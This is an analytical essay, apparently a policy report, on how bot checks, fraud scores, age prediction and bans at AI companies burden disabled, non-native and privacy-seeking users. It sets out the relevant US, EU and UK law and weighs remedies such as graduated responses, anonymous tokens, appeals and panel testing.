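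The First Circuit's reassurance about sample sizes also applies poorly to AI companies. Detecting the Reddit gap with 80% probability would take about 16,000 posts in each group. But with a million users in each group, even the difference between flag rates of 1.00% and 1.03% would be statistically significant. A court that accepted any statistically significant gap could find a disparate impact in almost every gate at a company that large, so a practical-significance requirement makes more sense there. That requirement should account for what happens to the people flagged, because losing an account is worse than having to tick a box.

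### The retreat of American enforcement

The main American laws on disparate impact cover jobs, housing and loans, so they don't apply to an AI subscription. Another law, Section 1981, covers contracts of every kind, but the Supreme Court reads it as banning only intentional race discrimination.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) briefly used a legal theory that might have filled the gap. From 2022 to 2024 it accused several car dealers of "unfair discrimination" under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair business practices in almost every industry. A commissioner had argued in 2020 that the agency should use this power against discriminatory algorithms. The FTC gave up the theory, and disparate-impact claims in general, in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate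 Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates to 7 August 2026. The statement notes that no court has ruled on the theory and that the one court to consider a similar theory rejected it.

An executive order of 23 April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) then removed this liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in organisations that receive federal money. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June, and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

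So the Education Department would no longer object if a university's AI assistant blocked foreign students more often than others, unless the university intended this. Students lost little, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lending, also adopted a rule limiting its fair-lending law to intentional discrimination. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that a civil rights group is suing to overturn it.

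Officials can't remove disparate impact from Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute, but they can read it narrowly. In its June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional. Almost any bot check would meet the office's standard, under which employers need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

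The EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the EEOC had sent its plan to withdraw them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the final decision is planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place.

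Title VII can therefore still apply to a classifier that screens job applicants. If an employer puts its application form behind a bot check that blocks more applicants of one national origin, or rejects cover letters that an AI-text detector flags, the applicants could sue without the EEOC's help.

Critics of disparate-impact law argue that nearly every policy affects some group more than others, so employers make decisions by race to avoid being sued. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, that discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. A company that set a different threshold for each ethnic group would face the same objection. Replacing a signal that misfires is different, because the company can do it for everyone without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

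The FTC also complains that agencies often guess people's race from their surnames and addresses. Claims about gates would have the same weakness, since companies rarely record a customer's first language.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach, arguing that the law's main question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. That question works well for gates too. A time-zone check, for instance, catches many bots, but it measures only whether a browser's clock agrees with its network address.

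Some states are moving the other way. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted rules that apply disparate impact to businesses open to the public as well as to jobs, housing and credit. Customers there have one of the better chances in the US of bringing a claim, though an AI company might argue that it isn't a "place" of public accommodation. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. These rules face federal pressure. The White House criticised Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" in its order against state AI laws it considers burdensome.

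### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law calls disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans it in services available to the public, but covers only race and ethnic origin and expressly excludes nationality. A 2004 directive covers sex. The EU's general ban on discrimination by age and disability applies only to employment, and governments have failed for well over a decade to agree on extending it to services. Some national laws go further, such as Germany's equal treatment act, which covers age and disability in everyday consumer contracts.

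In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a Bulgarian electricity company's fraud-prevention measure. The company hung its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, where customers couldn't read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said this was to prevent tampering. The CJEU accepted that aim but told the Bulgarian court to check whether the company could have achieved it in a less restrictive way. It also held that a disadvantage doesn't have to be serious to count, so having to solve an extra puzzle might be enough for the first step of a discrimination claim.

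*Jyske Finans* (2017) is less helpful to claimants. A Danish lender asked a customer for a passport or residence permit because his driving licence showed he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but didn't ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The CJEU found no discrimination by ethnic origin, because a person's country of birth doesn't by itself identify their ethnic group. An AI company could make the same argument about non-native speakers, who belong to many ethnic groups.

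EU customers may have a narrower remedy if the problem is a foreign bank card. Under the Geo-blocking Regulation, a trader that accepts a type of card can't apply different payment conditions because the card comes from another EU country, as long as the payer can authenticate the payment. A rule that sends every foreign card to extra checks would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether a risk score can use the card's country as one signal among many.

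The UK's Equality Act 2010 is broader than EU law. It treats nationality as part of race, and it covers disability and, for adults, age in most services. If a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, the provider must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The Supreme Court made such claims easier for people judged by opaque systems in *Essop* (2017). Black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white ones, and nobody knew why. The court held that claimants don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group, as long as they show that it does. A claimant could therefore rely on a gap in error rates without knowing which signal caused it. Statistics that could support a claim exist for the Department for Work and Pensions' welfare model, which referred foreign nationals for checks more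 than twice as often as UK nationals, but AI companies don't seem to have published any.

If age prediction puts a 19-year-old in the teen version of a product, the 19-year-old could claim indirect age discrimination in the UK, because the system probably misjudges young adults more often than 40-year-olds. But protecting children is a legitimate aim, and the company could justify the error fairly easily if the adult had a simple way to correct it.

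### When a score counts as a decision

Data protection law regulates what a company does with information about a person, so people don't need to belong to a protected group to use it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

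In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU decided who is responsible when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a loan applicant's score, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA told the applicant her score but kept the weighting secret and argued that the decision was the bank's. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, a phrase Michalsons quotes from the ruling. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, highlights the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

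In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, privacy lawyer Boardman explains that the duty now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

Cloudflare's bot scores and Stripe's fraud scores work in much the same way. If an AI company automatically blocks every visitor below a certain score, the company that calculated the score could be making the decision. But the ruling concerned credit scores, and SCHUFA ran its scoring as its own business. A bot-detection company may only be following its customer's instructions, in which case the AI company would probably be responsible. No court seems to have applied the ruling to a bot score.

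A company can avoid Article 22 by involving a human who can really change the outcome. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed drivers' accounts before deactivating them for suspected fraud. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. AI companies that combine classifiers with human review would have to show that their reviewers' involvement is more than symbolic.

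The UK loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person, hear their objections and offer human review. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. From January 2027, companies must also follow California's new rules on automated decisions. Those rules cover fields such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, so they seem to leave out access to an AI assistant.

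### Is a puzzle, a teen version or a ban "significant"?

The law firm TLT notes that the GDPR's example of a significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In their guidelines, European data protection authorities also consider whether a decision excludes someone or has lasting effects on their circumstances or choices.

A puzzle that takes someone half a minute to solve almost certainly doesn't affect them significantly, but one they can never solve amounts to a refusal, and they might face it on many sites. It is uncertain whether a court would consider those refusals together, since each site makes its own rules.

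Moving an adult to ChatGPT's teen version is a borderline case, because they keep most of the product. A court would be more likely to find a significant effect if the adult couldn't pass the age check, or if the company disabled the whole account until they passed, as Anthropic does.

A ban is the most likely of the three to qualify because it can end a paid contract, though a company could reply that the user can subscribe to a competitor. Small contracts have reached the CJEU before. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, less than the price of most AI subscriptions, because of an automated credit check. In 2024 an Amsterdam court also applied Article 22 to a paying user of X, formerly Twitter, after an automated system had temporarily hidden his account from searches. He used the account for work, which helped his case.

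### Explanations and objections

If Article 22 applies, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that the company must explain in plain terms which personal data it used and how. It doesn't have to disclose its formula, and complex equations wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. A blocked user might learn, for example, that the gate would have admitted them without a VPN.

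If a company objected that disclosure would help abusers, a court could follow the CJEU's answer to a similar argument about trade secrets. The CJEU requires the company to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

If a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" to process someone's data, as companies commonly do for security, that person can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, even when the effect on them isn't significant. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. A man who types with a switch could object to having his typing rhythm analysed. A privacy-conscious person could also object, but would need a more specific reason than disliking surveillance, such as being stalked.

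Some of these rights are awkward to use for the people who most want privacy. A Tor user stopped at a gate before logging in may have no account or name on file. If the company can't tell which records are theirs, it doesn't have to give them access or make corrections unless they provide more information about themselves.

### Consent to read the device

Another European rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, requires a website to get consent before storing information on a person's device or reading information from it, whatever the company later does with that information. The main exception is for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. European regulators interpret the rule to cover browser fingerprinting, including scripts that make the browser send information back. The rule generally doesn't cover checks that run on a company's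 own records, such as the hours at which an account is active.

A company can argue that its bot detector is strictly necessary, because a service overrun by bots can't serve anyone. The counterargument is that the chatbot would work for this user without reading their graphics chip. In 2012 the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a site may set cookies without consent to protect a service the user has requested, for example by detecting repeated failed logins, but they didn't extend this exemption to protecting other sites. A company whose detector uses what it learns on one site to protect thousands of others would therefore have trouble relying on the exemption.

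The French regulator, CNIL, applied data protection law to reCAPTCHA when it fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000 in 2023. One of its three findings was that Cityscoot had used the tool, which sent device information to Google, without telling users or asking for consent.

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only when a person gives it freely, so a site that needs consent has to accept a refusal. A site that blocks everyone who refuses isn't offering a free choice. Cloudflare's advice to allow fingerprinting temporarily illustrates the problem.

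The law may be moving in the companies' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an explicit exception for maintaining the security of a service the user has requested. The UK's 2025 act already lists preventing fraud in connection with such a service as a purpose that can be strictly necessary.

### Reasons and complaints under platform rules

The EU's Digital Services Act helps some people who lose an account. When a *hosting service*, which stores information for its users, suspends someone over illegal or prohibited content, it must give them a specific reason and say whether it used automation. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must offer a free complaints system and can't leave the decisions to software alone. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts.

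These duties don't fit AI assistants well. Storing chats is a kind of hosting, but most chats stay private, so the stricter platform duties may apply only to features such as a public gallery of user-made chatbots. If the act covers only account closures over content, as OpenAI seems to assume in its reports, someone banned on suspicion of sharing an account would have no right under it to a statement of reasons.

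A bot check, a blocked payment and a wrong age prediction also fall outside the duty to give reasons, because none of them is a response to content the user posted. The X user whose account disappeared from searches won under both laws because X had restricted him over a post without properly explaining why. Someone blocked at ChatGPT's first page would have to rely on the GDPR and the consent rule.

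## What would reduce the burden, and at what cost?

Companies could reduce the burden on many legitimate users without new technology, for example by slowing down an account they are unsure about instead of stopping it. Having a trusted party vouch for users could help more, particularly for people who hide their details online, but it could also shut out anyone no trusted party will vouch for. Researchers have hardly tested any of these remedies on the people who most need them.

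### Slowing people down before stopping them

In the earlier invented example, the threshold wrongly flags 1% of typical users and 9.2% of the atypical group, whose scores average one standard deviation higher. Suppose it also catches 90% of abusers, whose scores have the same spread. Raising the threshold until it flags only 0.1% of typical users reduces the atypical group's rate to 1.8%, but the classifier then catches only 70% of abusers, so three times as many get through.

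A graduated response would make this choice easier. The company could require a fallback check only from users who score above the higher threshold, and set an hourly usage limit for those who score between the two. The table assumes that the limit prevents 80% of the abuse from the accounts it applies to, and that the check stops every abuser.

| Response | Atypical users who must pass a check | Atypical users slowed down | Abuse that continues |
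|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone above the lower threshold | 9.2% | 0% | 10% |
| Check everyone above the higher threshold | 1.8% | 0% | 30% |
| Check above the higher threshold, slow down between the two | 1.8% | 7.4% | 14% |

Many honest people would never reach the limit, but a blind person who uses an assistant all day to describe images might reach it by lunchtime. An abuser can also get around a limit of this size by opening five times as many accounts, so the limit works only if each account costs something to open.

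Meta has tested a more elaborate version on Instagram and Facebook, described in *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025). The system chooses among responses such as doing nothing, showing a CAPTCHA, texting a code or blocking the request by predicting how much abuse will follow each one and how much it will harm ordinary use. In a two-week comparison with hand-written rules that chose responses from a classifier's results, the system reduced scraping, the automated copying of data from the site, by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no harm to Meta's measures of ordinary use. The researchers attribute the difference between the sites to how mature the systems being compared were.

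The system was too harsh on people using the mobile website. After a measure of that harm was added, the loss of users fell by 68%.

Most of these gains came from choosing better among responses that Meta already had. Adding one new response reduced abuse by 3%, which is probably a more realistic guide to what a single extra option would achieve. The measures also covered ordinary users as a whole, so a system that minimises total harm could still show a CAPTCHA to every switch user, because so few people would leave as a result.

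Simpler versions need no machine learning. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* suggests a second check for doubtful logins. It also suggests calculating scores without acting on them at first, then choosing thresholds based on the site's own traffic. For payments with low to middling scores, Google Cloud's *Best practices for protection from automated threats* suggests limiting attempts and blocking only purchases above a set value. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives an example that would help VPN users. A site that allows one person 10 requests a second could allow 100 from an address that many people share. An abuser on the same VPN would get the larger allowance too.

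Age restrictions could also be applied in stages. When an age prediction is uncertain, the system could remove only romantic role play and wait for stronger evidence before applying the full teen version. Some minors would then have access to other adult content for longer.

### Fallback checks that need different abilities

A second fallback check helps only people who fail the first and can pass the second. In the earlier example, 20% of the flagged atypical users failed the check. If a fifth of those people would also fail a second check, offering both cuts the failure rate to 4%, but the rate stays at 20% if everyone who fails the first also fails the second. The abilities each check requires therefore matter more than the number of checks.

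| Check | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Picture puzzle | Sight, and control of a pointer or keyboard |
| Audio puzzle | Hearing, and the ability to type what they hear |
| Code by email or text | An email account or phone, and time to copy the code |
| Live selfie | A steady camera, and willingness to show their face |
| Identity document | Current papers, and willingness to show them |
| Calculation done by the computer | A reasonably fast device |

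An emailed code would let in deafblind people who read email on a braille display. But an email address identifies the user, so the code should be one option among several.

Abusers can also choose the easiest check, so an alternative weakens the gate if it is easier to get past than the picture puzzle. *ThermoCAPTCHA* cites services that charge $1 to $4 for every thousand puzzles their workers solve, so an alternative that costs an abuser half a cent would not weaken the gate. accessibilite.public.lu reports that some blind people now ask language models to solve CAPTCHAs for them, with a high success rate. The puzzle then mainly stops blind people who don't know they can do this.

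### Signals that don't come from movement or writing

In a *proof-of-work* check, the site gives the visitor's computer a calculation that takes a few seconds. A single visitor barely notices, but a bot needs a lot of computing power to do it for every request. Visitors don't have to see, hear or move anything, although some versions still include a checkbox. The approach generally works well for accessibility and privacy, according to accessibilite.public.lu, but people with old phones wait longer.

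The method works less well for AI assistants than for contact forms. Renting a processor core costs a few cents an hour, so five seconds of calculation costs an abuser less than a hundredth of a cent. That is enough to discourage someone sending millions of spam messages, but not someone collecting free credit worth several dollars per account.

ThermoCAPTCHA replaces the puzzle with a thermal camera, which records heat instead of a recognisable face. The user triggers one image, and a model decides whether it contains a live person. In a controlled test, the model recognised 116 of 120 images (96.7%). It rejected printed photos and a heated mannequin. The study's 50 volunteers then each completed three thermal and three reCAPTCHA v2 checks. The table gives the success rate and average time.

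| Participants | ThermoCAPTCHA | reCAPTCHA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| No visual impairment (30) | 94.7%, 6.6 seconds | 82.5%, 13.3 seconds |
| Visually impaired, with glasses | 96.8%, 6.8 seconds | 70.6%, 14.5 seconds |
| Visually impaired, without glasses | 95.2%, 7.4 seconds | 48.4%, 20.0 seconds |

The gap in success is large, and the thermal check almost removed the difference between the groups. But glasses helped these participants, so the results are weak evidence about blind people who use screen readers. The percentages fit 60 successes in each visually impaired row, which suggests the same 20 visually impaired people took both sets of tests. The times aren't comparable, because the researchers timed reCAPTCHA from when the challenge appeared but their own system only from when the browser submitted the image.

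Few people own a thermal camera, though the researchers mention a $38 phone attachment. Anyone without a thermal camera gets an ordinary CAPTCHA. The system also ties each pass to the device's fingerprint so that workers can't solve checks on an abuser's behalf. A browser that changes its fingerprint to protect its user could therefore fail.

### Appeals that reach a person quickly

An appeal can correct mistakes that nobody anticipated. A useful appeal process lets people explain themselves in their own language or by voice, shows the reviewer more than the record that led to the ban, and keeps saved chats readable while the appeal is pending. No published study seems to have measured whether faster human review helps disabled or non-native users more than others.

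The main cost of reviewing appeals is staff time. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would require about 74 reviewers, each working 900 hours over six months. Abusers would appeal too, and could use a language model to write their excuses. Putting long-standing customers first would speed up many honest appeals, but newcomers and people who regularly delete their accounts would wait longest.

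Successful appeals, like passed fallback checks, also supply some of the labels that the classifier lacks. Wilson and colleagues list the size of the appeals team among the costs that a company weighs against abuse. That cost gives a company a reason to flag fewer honest people, but the company could also save money by making appeals harder to file.

### How an anonymous token works

*Privacy Pass* lets a trusted party vouch for a user without learning where the user goes next. It dates from 2018, when its designers wanted to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. It works as follows:

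1. A site asks the browser for a token and names the issuers it accepts.
2. The browser passes a check run by an *attester*, for example by solving a CAPTCHA.
3. The browser picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs the disguised number with its secret key.
5. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
6. The site verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and lets the visitor in.

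A small example shows how the disguise works. Suppose an issuer's public key is 33 and 3, its secret key is 7, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The browser picks the number 5 and the disguise 2, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28. The browser divides 28 by the disguise to get 14, and the site checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. With real keys, hundreds of digits long, only the holder of the secret key could have produced that 14. The issuer has seen 7 and 28 while the site has seen 5 and 14, so comparing their records doesn't reveal who the visitor is.

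Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide their users' network addresses. They should help VPN users most. A screen-reader user might solve one puzzle and then skip many, but someone who can't pass the attester's check gets no tokens.

Tokens also have security weaknesses. A site can't cancel the rest of a batch when someone starts to misbehave, and abusers can pool tokens from many devices. The IETF, which publishes the Privacy Pass standards, suggests limiting how fast issuers hand out tokens.

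### Who gets to vouch?

Apple's version, Private Access Tokens, certifies the device. It spares iPhone users some puzzles, but Mozilla (2026) objects that if it spread, access to the web would depend on owning expensive hardware from a few manufacturers and running software they approve. Someone with an old phone or a self-built Linux computer would not get a token.

The IETF warns that sites could discriminate against people whose devices can't get tokens, and recommends accepting several kinds of attester. But if an issuer accepts either a genuine device or a solved CAPTCHA, its token is only as reliable as whichever is easier to fake. Google has a similar scheme, Private State Tokens, which *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) lists among the few parts of Privacy Sandbox that Google is expected to keep.

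Mozilla's preferred design is PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft. It lets any service vouch for its users if it has evidence about them that an abuser can't easily copy, such as a paid subscription or an account in good standing. A VPN company, for example, could vouch for its subscribers. The browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential with a hidden counter. A site can raise or lower the counter without seeing its value, and can tell only that one of the services it trusts vouched for the visitor. According to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026), PACT was not live at the end of July.

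PACT still involves behavioural judgement. The party that manages the counter can lower it when a visitor's behaviour looks suspicious, and one manager may cover many sites. If its software mistook a person's switch input for a bot's, that person could lose access to all of them. Anonymity would make the mistake harder to correct. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) points out that allow lists don't work with anonymous visitors, so a site couldn't add a wrongly blocked person to one.

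Mozilla promises that people without endorsements would fall back to today's checks, such as CAPTCHAs. But the blog rud.is (2026) predicts a "ratchet effect", in which each site treats visitors without tokens with slightly more suspicion until a token is in practice compulsory.

Base rates support that prediction. Suppose bots make 57% of requests, as Cloudflare estimates, and 90% of honest requests carry a token while no bot requests do. Bots would then make up 93% of requests without tokens, and a site would have good reason to treat those visitors more harshly. rud.is cites a criticism that Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for web pages, and that people still account for about two thirds of all traffic. Even if so, bots would go from a third of all requests to 83% of those without tokens. The honest people without tokens would include Tor users and people whose accessibility tools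 can't obtain them.

rud.is asks for many independent issuers, an appeal for anyone refused a token, and a commitment never to penalise visitors who lack one. Cloudflare proposes a test of its own: anyone should be able to build their own device or browser and still use the web. If approval by particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works, it writes, "we should stop". Neither the commitment nor the test binds anyone yet.

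### Proving an age or a person without a name

The EU's age verification scheme applies the same idea to age. Porcelli (2026) explains in *Clear Human Web* that a dedicated provider loads a person's app with single-use proofs that they are above a certain age. A website checks each proof against a list of trusted providers and receives no other information about the person. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make the scheme available by the end of the year.

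If OpenAI accepted such a proof, an adult whom ChatGPT took for a minor could use it instead of sending Persona a selfie. This would help people whose age software underestimates from a selfie, but not people without documents if the provider relies on documents. A teenager could also pass as an adult by borrowing a parent's phone.

The privacy protection is incomplete because the provider has seen every ordinary proof it issued and could work with a website to identify the user. The scheme's preferred method, a *zero-knowledge proof*, prevents this by showing that the user has a valid proof without revealing which one. Age checks in the United States show what happens without such a design. In the states that require them, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that check ages, and it often asks for a face photo, a government document and the site the person is visiting.

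*Personhood credentials* would prove that someone is a real person, and each issuer would give a person at most one. A site could then limit each person to one free account without knowing anyone's name. If the limit held, a company would have much less reason to analyse typing or mouse movement at sign-up.

The difficulty is deciding who counts as a person and who checks. *Personhood credentials* (2024), the paper that proposed them, acknowledges that its own authors disagree about whether to rely on government documents, people vouching for one another, or biometrics. Each choice excludes someone:

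- Government documents exclude people without papers. Porcelli's design relies on the EU's digital identity wallet, so it would leave out people whose country doesn't issue one.
- World, a private project, scans irises and counts about 18 million verified people. Someone with a damaged iris, or who can't hold their gaze steady, might not be able to enrol.
- Vouching by other people is hardest for isolated people.

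*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) sets a demanding standard, under which only death or permanent incapacitation could cost someone their digital personhood.

Credentials don't stop abuse completely, since people can rent theirs out. Porcelli reports that users did this on Idena, which tested people in live sessions. A one-per-person rule would also make a wrongful ban worse. Someone banned by mistake today can sometimes open another account, but a person limited to one credential could not, so such a system would need better appeals than AI companies offer now.

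### Measuring errors without asking for a diagnosis

A company can't tell whether any of these remedies works for disabled people unless it can count how often the classifier misjudges them, and most users never say whether they are disabled. They shouldn't have to, because testers can group people by input method instead of diagnosis.

Testing with paid volunteers recruited through disability organisations, as in Gaggi's study, gives the clearest results. The test won't lock anybody out if the company records the score without acting on it, as Google suggests for new sites. ThermoCAPTCHA's choice of volunteers shows the risk of recruiting too narrowly.

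The panel doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose a large test has established that a gate wrongly flags 1% of typical users, and the company wants to know whether the rate for switch users is nearer 5%. It recruits 110 switch users, asks each of them to visit once, and decides in advance that four or more flags will count as evidence of a higher rate. If the true rate is 1%, it should expect about one flag, with only about a 2.5% chance of four or more. If the true rate is 5%, it should expect five or six flags, with about an 81% chance of at least four.

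If the company doesn't already know the rate for typical users, it needs a comparison group as well. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. For rates of 1% and 5%, the formula gives about 285 people per group. Screen-reader, switch and voice-control users need separate panels. Testing 11 people ten times each is less informative than testing 110 people once, because errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. At $100 per tester, a panel of 110 would cost $11,000.

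Having one tester repeat a visit with different assistive technology is cheaper, but an employee who has just switched on a screen reader won't move through a page like someone who has used one for twenty years.

A company can also invite its existing users to say how they use their computers, but this misses anyone the gate has already driven away, and some people will reasonably refuse. Cryptography could reduce what the others have to reveal. Mozilla proposes counting abuse by issuer with a method that splits each report into parts that are meaningless on their own, and the same method could count wrongful flags by group. To report a 1, a browser might send 8 to one server and −7 to another. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and only the combined total is meaningful. If the browser also reports a 0 for every other group, split in the same way, neither server learns which group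 the person belongs to. Bots could join and distort the count, so a company would still need a recruited panel to check it.

An independent auditor can hold the group labels while the company holds the scores, so neither has to publish individual records. The auditor needs the right to choose the groups and publish the rates. Otherwise a company could test only screen-reader users, find no problem and call the gate accessible.

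### Would openness help attackers?

Publishing a false-positive rate would reveal much less to abusers than publishing exact signals and thresholds, which companies have good reason to keep secret. Companies may still object that publishing their errors would teach abusers how to get in. But a bot's author who learns that a gate wrongly flags 5% of switch users still doesn't know which measurement caused the flags. Abusers can learn more by sending thousands of test requests and seeing which ones pass than they would from an annual percentage. DataDome already advertises its false-positive rate, so at least one vendor doesn't consider the overall figure too dangerous to publish.

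Miss rates are more sensitive than false-positive rates, because abusers can concentrate on the kinds of abuse that a classifier often misses. A company could give the miss rates to an auditor and publish the false-positive rates by group.

The risk is greater if a company responds to its results by exempting a group of users. If it let through everyone who appeared to use an assistive switch, bots would soon imitate switch users. Removing the faulty signal for everyone, or offering all users another check, leaves bots no exempt group to imitate.

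Loosening a gate can let in more abuse, as the threshold example shows, and attackers adapt to whatever replaces it. Wilson and colleagues saw attackers learn to evade one of Meta's responses, and the system then used that response less often. A company should therefore test a change on a small share of its traffic and measure the abuse it lets in and the wrongful flags it prevents. Those measurements could also help a court decide whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.
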